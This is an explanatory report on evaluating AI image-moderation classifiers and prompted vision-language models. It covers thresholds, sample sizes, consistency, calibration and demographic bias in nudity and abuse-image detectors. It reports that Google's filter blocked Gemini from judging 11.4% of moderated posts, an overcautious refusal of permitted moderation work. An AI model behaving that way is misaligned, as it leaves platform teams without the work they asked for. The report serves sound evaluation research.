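Gemini refused to judge 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt included examples, up from 0.7% with written rules, possibly because the examples were explicit. Examples also cost considerably more to process. If a policy can be written down clearly, it is better to start with written rules and add a few examples for cases that the rules leave unclear.

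### Guard models on platform posts

The researchers also compared two guard models, each with a general-purpose model from the same company. The table below shows the results on random posts, except for the last column, which gives the share of the separate group of safe posts that each model flagged.

| Model | Policy | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Safe posts flagged, of 964 | F1 | Flagged in the safe group |
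|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4's score of 0.14 partly reflects a difference in policies. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a model for detecting problematic prompts and responses in AI systems. An artistic nude or a rude reply may not break Llama Guard 4's own rules. Its score of 0.24 under Bluesky's rules is fairer, but still well below Llama 4 Scout's.

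The moderated posts give stronger evidence because about 750 of them are unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 53% of those under its own policy and 61% under Bluesky's, while Llama 4 Scout caught 96%. Even with Bluesky's definitions in the prompt, Llama Guard 4 often missed nudity and insults that Llama 4 Scout flagged.

Besides safety training, Llama Guard 4's smaller size could account for some of the difference. According to Meta's *llama-guard-4-12b*, developers made the model by pruning Llama 4 Scout, which means removing part of the network, and then fine-tuning what was left.

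The comparison is even less direct for Shieldstral. The researchers call Mistral Small 3.2 its base model, but *Shieldstral* says the base is the much smaller Ministral-3B. The results therefore can't show how safety training affected Shieldstral.

Shieldstral's low F1 also depends on using the default threshold of 0.5 for all ten questions. A higher threshold might have removed many of its 315 false positives, but without the scores for individual posts, we can't tell how many more violations the model would have missed.

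Neither guard was trained on Bluesky's labels. LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision did best under the policies they were trained on, so a small classifier trained on a few thousand Bluesky decisions would be harder for the prompted models to beat. ModerationBench's only comparison of that kind is with Hive, through Bluesky's own system.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should depend on how many images a platform receives and what happens to the ones it flags. Bluesky's users upload about half a million posts with images or video every day. Gemini would wrongly flag about 6,600 of these a day if its false positive rate on random posts held for them.

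Suppose a team measures a classifier's recall and false positive rate at three thresholds, using labelled development images. It can then estimate what would happen to 100,000 uploads if 2.7% of them were unsafe:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 6.0% | 2,565 | 5,838 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 1.5% | 2,295 | 1,460 | 61% |
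| 0.95 | 65% | 0.3% | 1,755 | 292 | 86% |

If its reviewers can check 4,000 images, the team could set the threshold at 0.80. It could also use two thresholds, acting automatically on images above 0.95 and sending those between 0.80 and 0.95 to reviewers. Reviewers would then see only 1,708 images, 540 of them unsafe. The 292 safe images above 0.95 would get no review, which may be acceptable if the platform only adds a warning but not if it deletes them. Bluesky similarly says it can act immediately on high-confidence signals and sends less certain ones to moderators.

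A score can look more reliable than it is if the team checked it on a test set with too many unsafe images. Suppose that half of a test set is unsafe, and that nine in ten of the images scoring around 0.9 are unsafe. The odds for such an image are 9 to 1. To adjust for the lower prevalence in live uploads, multiply these odds by the ratio of the prevalence odds:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{live}} = \text{odds}_{\text{test}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1 - \pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1 - \pi_{\text{test}})}$$

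At a prevalence of 2.7%, the odds fall from 9 to 0.25, so only one in five live images with the same score would be unsafe. The formula assumes that the safe and unsafe images in the test set resemble the live ones, which is rarely quite true.

Different rules may need different thresholds. Bluesky's published thresholds for Hive scores are 0.90 for sexual activity, 0.96 for self-harm and 0.98 for underwear. In 22 of the 36 missed images that Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues found, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below its threshold. The underwear scores typically fell short by 0.07 or 0.08. Lower thresholds would have caught some of these images, but nobody measured how many more safe images they would have flagged, so the current thresholds may still be reasonable.

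Lower thresholds wouldn't have caught the other 14. Hive gave them high scores for cleavage, general suggestiveness and similar traits, which Bluesky's rules don't cover. The platform would need a new rule to catch them, and a rule against cleavage would flag many pictures that it presumably wants to allow. A prompted model can use more of the context, but a team can adjust its threshold only if it produces a score. The five-point confidence rating used with ModerationBench allows far fewer threshold settings than a yes-score.

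### How many images to label

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of unsafe images in the test set. Solving the earlier formula for that number gives

$$n = \frac{3.84\, r(1 - r)}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin the team is willing to accept. For a recall of about 0.67 and a prevalence of 2.7%, the numbers are:

| Margin either way | Unsafe images needed | Random images to label |
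|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 24 | about 900 |
| 0.10 | 85 | about 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 340 | about 12,600 |
| 0.03 | 944 | about 35,000 |

The false positive rate is much easier to measure because safe images are plentiful. About 1,500 are enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. If a classifier flags none of $n$ safe images, its true rate is probably below $3/n$. Bluesky had no false positives on 964 safe posts, so its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 1,500 posts a day at half a million uploads a day.

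Labelling only the flagged images saves work but can't measure recall. Suppose a model flags 600 of 20,000 live images, and the team labels all 600 plus a random 2,000 of the 19,400 that passed. The team finds 360 unsafe images among the flagged ones and ten among the 2,000. Each of those ten represents 9.7 images that passed, so the model missed about 97 unsafe images, and its recall is about 360/457, or 79%.

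There could easily have been five or 18 misses instead of ten, which would put recall anywhere from about 67% to 88%. Labelling 2,600 images completely at random would give a similar margin for recall, but labelling all the flagged images narrows the margin for precision from 11 percentage points to about four.

A team comparing two moderators should run both on the same images and look at those where their results differ. If one catches 20 violations that the other misses, and misses five that the other catches, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even if neither recall is known precisely. Adding past violations and safe images that resemble them gives the team more of these differing results, but the team should report results on the added images separately and estimate precision only from random uploads.

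## Consistency of verdicts and of the reasons behind them

Recall and precision are averages over many images. A moderator can do well on both and still flag a photograph on Monday and pass the same photograph on Tuesday, or flag it for a reason that has nothing to do with the rule it breaks. A platform that has to explain its decisions to users should test for this separately, with four checks:

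| Check | What changes | What stays fixed | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Images, prompt, model version, settings | Share of images with mixed verdicts, and the number of runs |
| Wording | The phrasing of the policy | Its meaning, the images, the model | Images that switch to "unsafe" and images that switch to "safe", counted separately |
| Second model | The model | Images and prompt | Overall agreement, and the share of flagged images that both models flag |
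| Reasons | Nothing | Images, prompt, verdicts | Whether the cited rule exists, whether the image meets its conditions, and whether the verdict follows |

A few hundred images are enough to start testing consistency, and many should be borderline because verdicts on clear cases rarely change. Verdicts that are stable on ordinary images may still change when someone alters an image to fool the model.

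### Repeating the same query

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* used a temperature of 0 to make its results deterministic, but this may not be enough for models that reason before they answer.

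*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that verdicts varied even at a temperature of 0. When the researchers sent identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times, accuracy differed by seven percentage points (three of 43 clips) between the best and worst runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the labels of 16% to 37% of the clips changed between runs, depending on the set-up. Autism screening is very different from image moderation, and 43 clips is a small sample, so these results suggest that moderation verdicts may also vary, but not by how much.

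*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) measured modal agreement, the share of runs that gave an item's most common verdict. Over ten runs, it averaged 81% for four Claude models checking code for vulnerabilities. The verdicts were less stable than this figure suggests, since ten coin tosses per item would average about 62%. Only about eight of the 26 items got the same verdict every time.

The share of images with mixed verdicts depends on the number of runs. If a model flags an image 90% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of giving mixed verdicts, and ten runs have a 65% chance. A user who uploads the image ten times therefore has about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. A platform can prevent this by storing its first verdict and reusing it for identical files.

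Small trained classifiers such as Q16 vary much less when run repeatedly on the same image, since they compute a score directly and don't sample any text. The same is true of *Shieldstral*, whose yes-score comes from a single pass through the model, and of any prompted model scored the same way.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models gave their most common answer in 93% of runs on a set of visual questions unrelated to moderation, yet only 18% of their answers were correct. A majority vote over repeated runs would hardly have improved accuracy.

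### Rewording the policy

In the best-known measurement for images, from 2024, GPT-4V had F1 scores of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.71 on UnsafeBench with three different prompts. Only the last two prompts included definitions of unsafe content, so the 0.03 gap between their scores is closer to a pure effect of wording.

Qu and colleagues handled the variation by taking a majority vote over the three prompts. The vote scored 0.709, about the same as the third prompt alone, but needed three times as many queries. Voting works best when the prompts lead to different mistakes, and these three probably led to many of the same ones.

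Newer models seem more stable, but the evidence is weaker than the high percentages suggest. On ModerationBench's random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 96% of Qwen3.5's stayed the same across four versions of the policy with different amounts of detail. But nearly all of these posts are harmless, and a model that never flagged anything would score 100%. Gemma's verdict changed on about 50 posts, more than the 38 it flagged under the full policy, so the choice of policy text affected a large share of the posts it flagged under at least one version.

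Those four versions also differed in content. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested rewording alone, giving five leading models ten text scenarios in two phrasings each. Each model gave both phrasings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, a model that was consistent on all ten could still change its verdict on a fifth of other scenarios when they are reworded.

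Switching from written rules to examples of past decisions changes more labels. Gemma gave 82.4% of the moderated posts the same label under both methods. In 27 cases, it passed a post under the written rules but flagged it when given examples, and the human label matched the written-rules verdict in 22 of them.

Shieldstral's developers trained it on many paraphrases of each question, but they tested how well it adapts to new policies with one fixed question per category. That test therefore doesn't measure how much rewording a question affects the model's scores. A team can measure this with several paraphrases and with reversed questions. If an image gets a yes-score of 0.9 for "Does this image show violence?", it should get about 0.1 for "Is this image free of violence?"

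A test of how prompt wording affects verdicts needs a baseline, which is how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. If 4% of verdicts change when a team repeats the original prompt and 5% change when it rewords the prompt, the wording has little effect.

### Giving two models the same policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* measured agreement between models with Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is less sensitive to rare labels. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is

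$$p_e = 2u(1 - u)$$

where $u$ is the share of images flagged, averaged over the two models.

Suppose two models each flag 30 of 1,000 images, with only 15 flagged by both. They agree on 970 images, which gives a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.97, although each model does not flag half of the images the other flags. When few images are unsafe, the overlap between flags is more informative than either statistic.

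On the moderated posts, where most content is unsafe, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78 across 11 labels, and gave the same label to roughly four posts in five. Many disagreements were between similar labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", and would not change a verdict of safe or unsafe. Others would, especially on posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe.

Models can agree and still be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistakes. In UnsafeBench, Q16 and GPT-4V both classified the same 58 hateful images as safe. Teams that send reviewers the images on which models disagree should therefore also send a random sample of those on which they agree.

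When Lu and colleagues labelled RuleSafe-VL, they queried GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 twice each and sent every case without a unanimous answer to experts. The experts confirmed the majority's answer in 651 cases, changed the answer or settled a tie in 440, and discarded 86, so a majority vote would have left many of these labels wrong or undecided. The experts audited only a random 300 of the unanimous cases, so mistakes that both models make may remain in the benchmark.

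### Checking the stated reason

To compare the models' reasons, ModerationBench asked each model to follow its verdict with a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. It then counted how often each model cited each of the policy's 177 rules.

Gemma and Qwen cited similar rules when they agreed on the label (rank correlation 0.82), but less similar ones when they disagreed (0.58). The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models read the policy differently. That is plausible, but the method would produce some of the difference anyway, because a model that has just labelled a post "porn" will naturally quote the rule on porn. The prompt also told models that had allowed a post to quote the text that permits it, which partly explains why the more lenient model cited exceptions.

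One post said that punching Nazis should be an American tradition. Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence, while Qwen allowed it and quoted the passage permitting vigorous debate. Both passages are in the policy, so checking that a quotation is real can catch an invented rule but can't show which of these verdicts is right.

People also had trouble settling such cases. The two reviewers barely agreed on which model's verdict was better (kappa 0.27) or which model had quoted more suitable rules for its verdict (0.25). Their preference was clearer for some types of disagreement between the models. When Gemma chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time.

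Consistent explanations are also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Chance and Chang asked for each text verdict three times, and three of their models gave essentially identical reasons each time. They point out that this agreement shows how decisive a model is, since the three answers are not independent attempts.

A better check is to ask the model separately what the image shows. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. Each pair comes with a request, such as "Can I cross now?", that is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. The researchers asked three open VLMs for a safety verdict and separately asked them a factual question about the edited region.

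The models judged an unsafe image safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they answered the factual question about the image correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but in 54 of the 78 cases the models were right about both images in the pair. So in most of the misses, the model had recognized the hazard. These tests concern requests to an assistant, and the proportion may differ for uploaded images, where the picture itself breaks the rule.

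A moderation team can run the same check with preconditions. The team asks the model whether each precondition holds, uses a simple program to work out the verdict from the answers, and compares it with the verdict the model gave when given the whole rule. If the two differ, the model has either misjudged a visible fact or combined the facts wrongly, and a reviewer can see which.

### RuleSafe-VL: from rules to decisions

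RuleSafe-VL, published in May 2026, tests these steps one at a time. Lu and colleagues took rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They paired the rules with 2,166 cases, each consisting of an image and a text, and set four tasks:

1. Identify which simple rules apply to the case.
2. Identify how the rules interact, for example whether an exception for raising awareness overrides a ban. This task uses only the policy text.
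3. Decide whether the case contains enough information for a verdict. In 1,248 of the cases, it doesn't.
4. Give the verdict once the missing audience or purpose is known.

The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of cases the model judged correctly for every audience and purpose tested.

| Model | Rules that apply | How rules interact | Enough information? | Verdict with context | All contexts right |
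|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

The last column has the largest gap between models and people. Claude Opus 4.6 did fairly well on single verdicts but got every version of a case right only about a third of the time. A moderator with this weakness might correctly block a graphic picture for children but also block it in a medical lesson where the policy allows it. InternVL3.5-8B showed this pattern clearly, as it was right on 99.5% of the combinations that break the policy but on only 22.4% of those that comply.

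Gemini scored low on the third task because it usually treated cases as having enough information to decide, even when they didn't. It recognized at least 90% of the cases with enough information, but only 4% to 13% of those without. Adding the relevant rules to the prompt changed the models' scores on this task by −3.8 to +5.5 points, and prompting them to consider how conditions interact changed the scores by −4.4 to +2.2 points. The successors to these models may do better.

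LlavaGuard scored 83.7 on rules about what the content shows, the highest of all the models, but only 35.9 on rules about the content's purpose. It could barely describe how rules interact, scoring 4.7. Because it was never trained to give such descriptions, that score is weak evidence about its ordinary verdicts, but it does suggest that a platform shouldn't rely on LlavaGuard to explain how an exception led to a decision.

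### Refusals and unusable answers

A small classifier always returns a score, but a prompted model may refuse or write something that software can't read. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely refused when given written rules, but on a platform with 500,000 image posts a day, even a 0.1% refusal rate would affect 500 posts daily.

In the tests with examples, a filter in Google's service blocked requests for 11.4% of the moderated posts before Gemini could answer, so rewriting the instructions might not have helped. Half of the blocked posts were labelled sexual, porn or nudity. GPT-5.6 refused none of the same requests.

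How a test counts refusals can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 unsafe images, passes 10 and refuses 10. Its recall is 80% if refusals count as "safe", 90% if they count as "unsafe" and 89% if the test leaves them out. The team should record refusals as a third outcome and have people review the refused images.

Unclear answers are usually less of a problem. Qu and colleagues found that about 0.1% of their VLMs' answers contained no clear verdict, and assigned those answers a verdict at random. But some guard models can't follow a new format. Lu and colleagues had to leave GuardReasoner-VL out of two tasks because it answered "harmful" or "unharmful", which didn't fit the labels they needed.

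Yes-scores avoid the problem of unreadable text answers, but they can hide a refusal if the model gives "Yes" and "No" together little of the probability. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that this combined probability was at least 99.7% in their three main models but could be as low as 42% in a newer model, Muse Glimmer.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of violations, so that about 80% of the images scored 0.8 are unsafe. To check this, a team groups labelled images by score and compares each group's average score with its share of unsafe images. For example:

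| Yes-score | Images | Average score | Actually unsafe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.04 | 3% | 1 point |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 0.95 | 70% | 25 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 25, or about 10 points, even though the gap is 25 points among the images the platform would act on. On live uploads, where most images score near 0, the ECE could be very low even if the high scores were badly wrong.

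The most detailed evidence on guard models concerns text. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine trained guards on 12 datasets. They computed scores from token probabilities, as for a yes-score, and grouped verdicts by the model's confidence in its answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe". The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% for users' prompts and from 11% to 28% for AI responses. Several guards had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts, far more than their accuracy justified.

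Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining. One method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, but 0.5, the usual cut-off, stays the same, so no verdict changes. Temperature scaling lowered the average error on AI responses for eight of the nine guards, but by at most about three points. They fitted the constant on a different dataset, and one fitted on a platform's own images might work better.

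Another method corrects for the score the model gives to an empty input, much as CLUE uses the score without the image. It reduced the error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14% to 24%, so a correction like this needs testing on each model before use.

Comparable measurements for images are scarce, but both prompted and trained models show signs of poor calibration. Wang and colleagues found that a prompted VLM gave many real violations yes-scores below 0.5. Shieldstral's scores were too high on random Bluesky posts, where only 7% of those it scored 0.5 or higher on any of ten questions were unsafe. This is partly because each post was scored on ten questions. Shieldstral's developers also duplicated positive examples in training to balance the classes, which could make "yes" seem more common than it is on a real platform.

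A model's stated confidence is not a reliable score. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the models that were right 18% of the time reported an average confidence of 91%. If a provider doesn't share token probabilities, a team could run each image through the model ten times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score. That score still needs checking against labels, and it is of little use if the model nearly always repeats its first answer.

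## Unequal error rates across groups of people

A moderator can judge the same image consistently and still make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. It may flag harmless pictures of one group more often, such as by removing a woman's beach photograph but allowing a similar one of a man. It may also miss more of the images that harm a particular group, such as racist cartoons. An average error rate over all images can hide both problems.

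### What to compare

A team can look for unfair flags by measuring the false positive rate separately on safe images of each group. It can look for unequal protection by measuring recall on unsafe images that show or target each group.

Precision is a poor measure of unequal error rates, because the share of images that are unsafe can differ between groups. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for every group, precision would be 70% for a group with 5% unsafe images and 31% for a group with 1%.

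Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, describe a stricter comparison called counterfactual fairness. It changes the group and keeps everything else the same:

$$r(x) - r(x') \le e$$

This was written for image generators, with $r$ as the rate of harmful outputs, but it also works for moderators. For a moderator, $x$ could be a set of photographs of women jogging, $x'$ the same photographs with men in their place, $r$ the share flagged, and $e$ the largest difference between the two shares that the team will accept.

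### Differences written into the policy

One of the 14 rules that Wang and colleagues used to test CLUE restricts images of women's breasts but not men's chests. A moderator that applied it perfectly would flag a topless woman and pass a topless man on the same beach. Both decisions would be correct under the policy, so the error rates for women and men would look equal. The counterfactual comparison would show the difference because it counts flags, not errors.

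Such a rule also requires the model to predict each person's sex from their appearance, and the prediction is most likely to be wrong for transgender and gender-nonconforming people. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), which concerns text, cites studies showing that platforms remove a disproportionate share of transgender people's posts, often after mislabelling them as "adult" or "toxic".

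The test images for the CLUE rule wouldn't reveal this problem. The safe ones were meant to show nude men, so a model could do well on the rule just by telling men from women.

A platform may have reasons to keep a rule like this, such as local law or its users' expectations. But rules that never mention gender can also lead to unequal treatment. A ban on visible cleavage, for example, would affect almost only women.

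### What classifiers learn from labels and pretraining

A classifier can learn the prejudices of the people who labelled its training data. Chance and Chang cite research on how annotators' beliefs and identities bias the detection of toxic text, but there is less evidence on image labels. A team can check its own labels using pairs of images that differ only in the person's gender, showing each labeller one image from each pair. If labellers call the woman's version unsafe more often under a rule that should apply equally to both, a classifier trained on their labels will probably do the same.

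A classifier can become biased even when its training labels are accurate. If most of the pornographic images in the training set show women and the safe images show a wide range of subjects, the classifier can lower its training error by treating a woman's face as a sign of pornography.

Other associations come from pretraining. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to mark people in a collection of 400 million image-text pairs and label their perceived gender and ethnicity. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with content related to crime. A linear fit on co-occurrence rates in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, but it makes the training data a likely source of much of the bias.

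Every moderator built on CLIP could inherit such associations, as could prompted VLMs that use its image encoder.

### Women's photographs and nudity detectors

The most direct evidence is an audit of three trained or ready-made nudity filters. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran them on two public image collections in which people had already marked the perceived gender of everyone shown. One, Google Conceptual Captions, came from automated web searches. The other, MSCOCO, contains photographs labelled with the objects in them. Leu and colleagues treated all the images as safe and used the same threshold for everyone. The false positive rates were:

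| Classifier | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| NSFW-CNN, an ordinary image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector flagged web images of women 28 times as often as web images of men. It wrongly flagged one of about 11,700 pictures without people.

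The images were not matched, so differences in clothing or pose could explain some of the gap. Some of the web images may have been suggestive enough to break a strict policy. But the flagged pictures of women mostly showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating and posing for a camera.

To find which parts of an image raised the score from LAION's detector, Leu and colleagues also hid random regions and recorded how the score changed. The most influential region was usually a face, and mostly a woman's. In one picture it was a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. The filters flagged few images of men, and many of those showed men with feminine or gender-nonconforming traits. These observations come from inspecting examples, so they don't show how often each cue caused an error.

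The Stable Diffusion filter uses the same kind of frozen CLIP encoder as LAION's detector but had a far smaller gender gap. The filter adds no trained layer to CLIP, so much of the gap in LAION's detector probably came from its safety training and not from CLIP, though the tools' thresholds also differ.

In both collections, the filters flagged images of lighter-skinned people more often than images of darker-skinned people. LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of web images of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of those of darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution because there were eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups of images may differ in other ways, such as in the proportion of women.

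Flagging rates also varied by age. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of images of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. The Stable Diffusion filter had its highest rate, 9.1%, on children under 15. Many of the flagged images of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies, and some platforms might want a person to check such images.

These errors can spread when developers use a detector to clean training data. The web images in the audit included 1.75 pictures of men for each picture of women. Removing everything LAION's detector flagged would raise that ratio to 2.14, leaving an even smaller share of pictures of women to train a model on.

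Unequal error rates can also distort research. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a nudity detector to study how image generators sexualize women, but acknowledged that such detectors may flag women more often. Some of the measured difference could come from the detector instead of the generator.

### Artistic nudes

The gender gap is smaller and less consistent when all the pictures show nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three trained classifiers on 3,173 artworks from WikiArt. It counted every artwork as safe and measured recall on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

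| Classifier | Female nudes flagged | Male nudes flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2, Yahoo's model | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged images of women significantly more often than images of men. OpenNSFW2 showed no clear gender gap but had a high error rate for both, flagging over a third of the images in each group. Private Detector had the fewest false positives, largely because it was less likely to flag nudity of any kind.

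Of the 81 artworks that all three classifiers flagged, 75 (93%) showed at least one woman, but women made up about four fifths of the nudes in the collection. Artistic style also seems to matter. The 81 included 11 of Zinaida Serebriakova's 53 paintings but only three of Amedeo Modigliani's 54.

Riccio and colleagues also tested 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. The artists had supplied these works to a campaign group, so they can't be used to estimate how often platforms remove art or to tell whether platforms remove images of women's bodies more often than images of men's.

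### Abuse images that a classifier misses

Most audits measure only false positives, partly because unsafe images are hard to obtain and sometimes illegal to possess. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's data and performance, for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had given the company controlled access to material from past cases.

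Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in each of the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier gives Black children much less protection than other children.

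The figures don't show what caused the gap. The training set may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images may have differed in quality or setting. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so results by skin tone might look different.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* praises OpenAI for publishing the gap in error rates between groups, since other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards and could have larger gaps. It also explains that some developers avoid training on abuse images and instead combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Such a system could inherit group differences from either part.

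The results also show why a low false positive rate isn't always good for a group. The nudity filters in the 2024 audit flagged fewer safe images of darker-skinned people, while OpenAI's classifier caught fewer unsafe images of Black children. A classifier that gave lower scores to images of darker-skinned people would do both. The two results come from different classifiers, so it isn't known whether any of them does this. If one did, measuring only false positives would make the bias look like an advantage for the group.

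### What is known about vision-language models

Direct audits of prompted VLMs as image moderators are very scarce. The best available evidence comes from other tasks.

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, introduced GRAS, a test of bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. They showed five small open VLMs 5,010 images of faces and asked whether each person had any of 100 personality traits, such as "loyal" or "vulgar". They chose traits that nobody can see in a photograph, so a difference between groups should reflect the model's associations. They asked about each trait in five wordings and recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes".

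The GRAS score is the number of traits, out of 100, on which the groups differ significantly in at least one wording, averaged over the four attributes. The five models scored between 98 and 100. An unbiased model would not score 0, as Malik and colleagues suggest it should. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of five tests, it would score as much as

$$100 \times (1 - 0.95^5) \approx 23$$

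if the tests were independent. The models are far above that, so the differences are real. But with thousands of images, even a tiny difference can be significant, so a score of 98 doesn't mean the bias is large.

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave men above-average "Yes" probabilities for all 50 negative traits in at least one prompt wording, but did so for women on none of them. All five models gave people labelled Middle Eastern above-average probabilities for at least 88% of the negative traits.

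These questions concern personality, not moderation. A prompted moderator may use the same "Yes" probability, but its questions concern visible content, so the image should influence the answer more. If the associations do carry over to moderation, they might produce more false positives for men under rules about threats or crime, even though the nudity filters flagged more women.

Two broader tests also give partial evidence. *MMDT* (2025) tested eight VLMs on social stereotypes and decisions about people and found that gender bias seemed more pronounced than race or age bias. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that also accept sound and found that gaps between groups were generally smaller on image and video tasks, such as recognizing activities, than on audio tasks. This is mildly encouraging, because recognizing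 an activity is closer to moderation than guessing someone's character is.

Riccio and colleagues tested a zero-shot moderator, using CLIP rather than a VLM that writes text. They matched each image against five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography. CLIP passed 84.7% of the removed contemporary works, more than any of the trained classifiers, and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. It caught 82.8% of the pornography, less than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2. They don't report its errors by gender, so it might have flagged less art overall but kept the same gap between genders.

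### Running an audit

An audit should start with a particular rule and the groups it could affect. To test a nudity rule, auditors need images of women, men and gender-nonconforming people. For a weapons rule, they might use images of people with different skin tones holding the same tools or toys.

The images should match in clothing, pose, framing and setting. A team can look for similar photographs or use an image editor to change only the person. It should edit equal numbers in each direction, for example from man to woman and woman to man, because editing could change the score. People who haven't seen the other version should then label each image under the policy.

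The team should run every image with the same model version, prompt and threshold. If it used a stricter threshold for one group, it couldn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the model. It should repeat the comparison at a few other thresholds, since a gap may appear only near the one in use. For a prompted model, it should also try several wordings, because Malik and colleagues found that the wording affected how much bias they measured.

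The number of images depends on the size of the gap. For two separate groups with false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

safe images. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% significance test.

| False positive rates | Safe images per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
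| 2% and 1% | about 2,320 |

The same formula works for recall. Detecting a gap as large as 61.3% against 84.5% would take only about 54 unsafe images per group.

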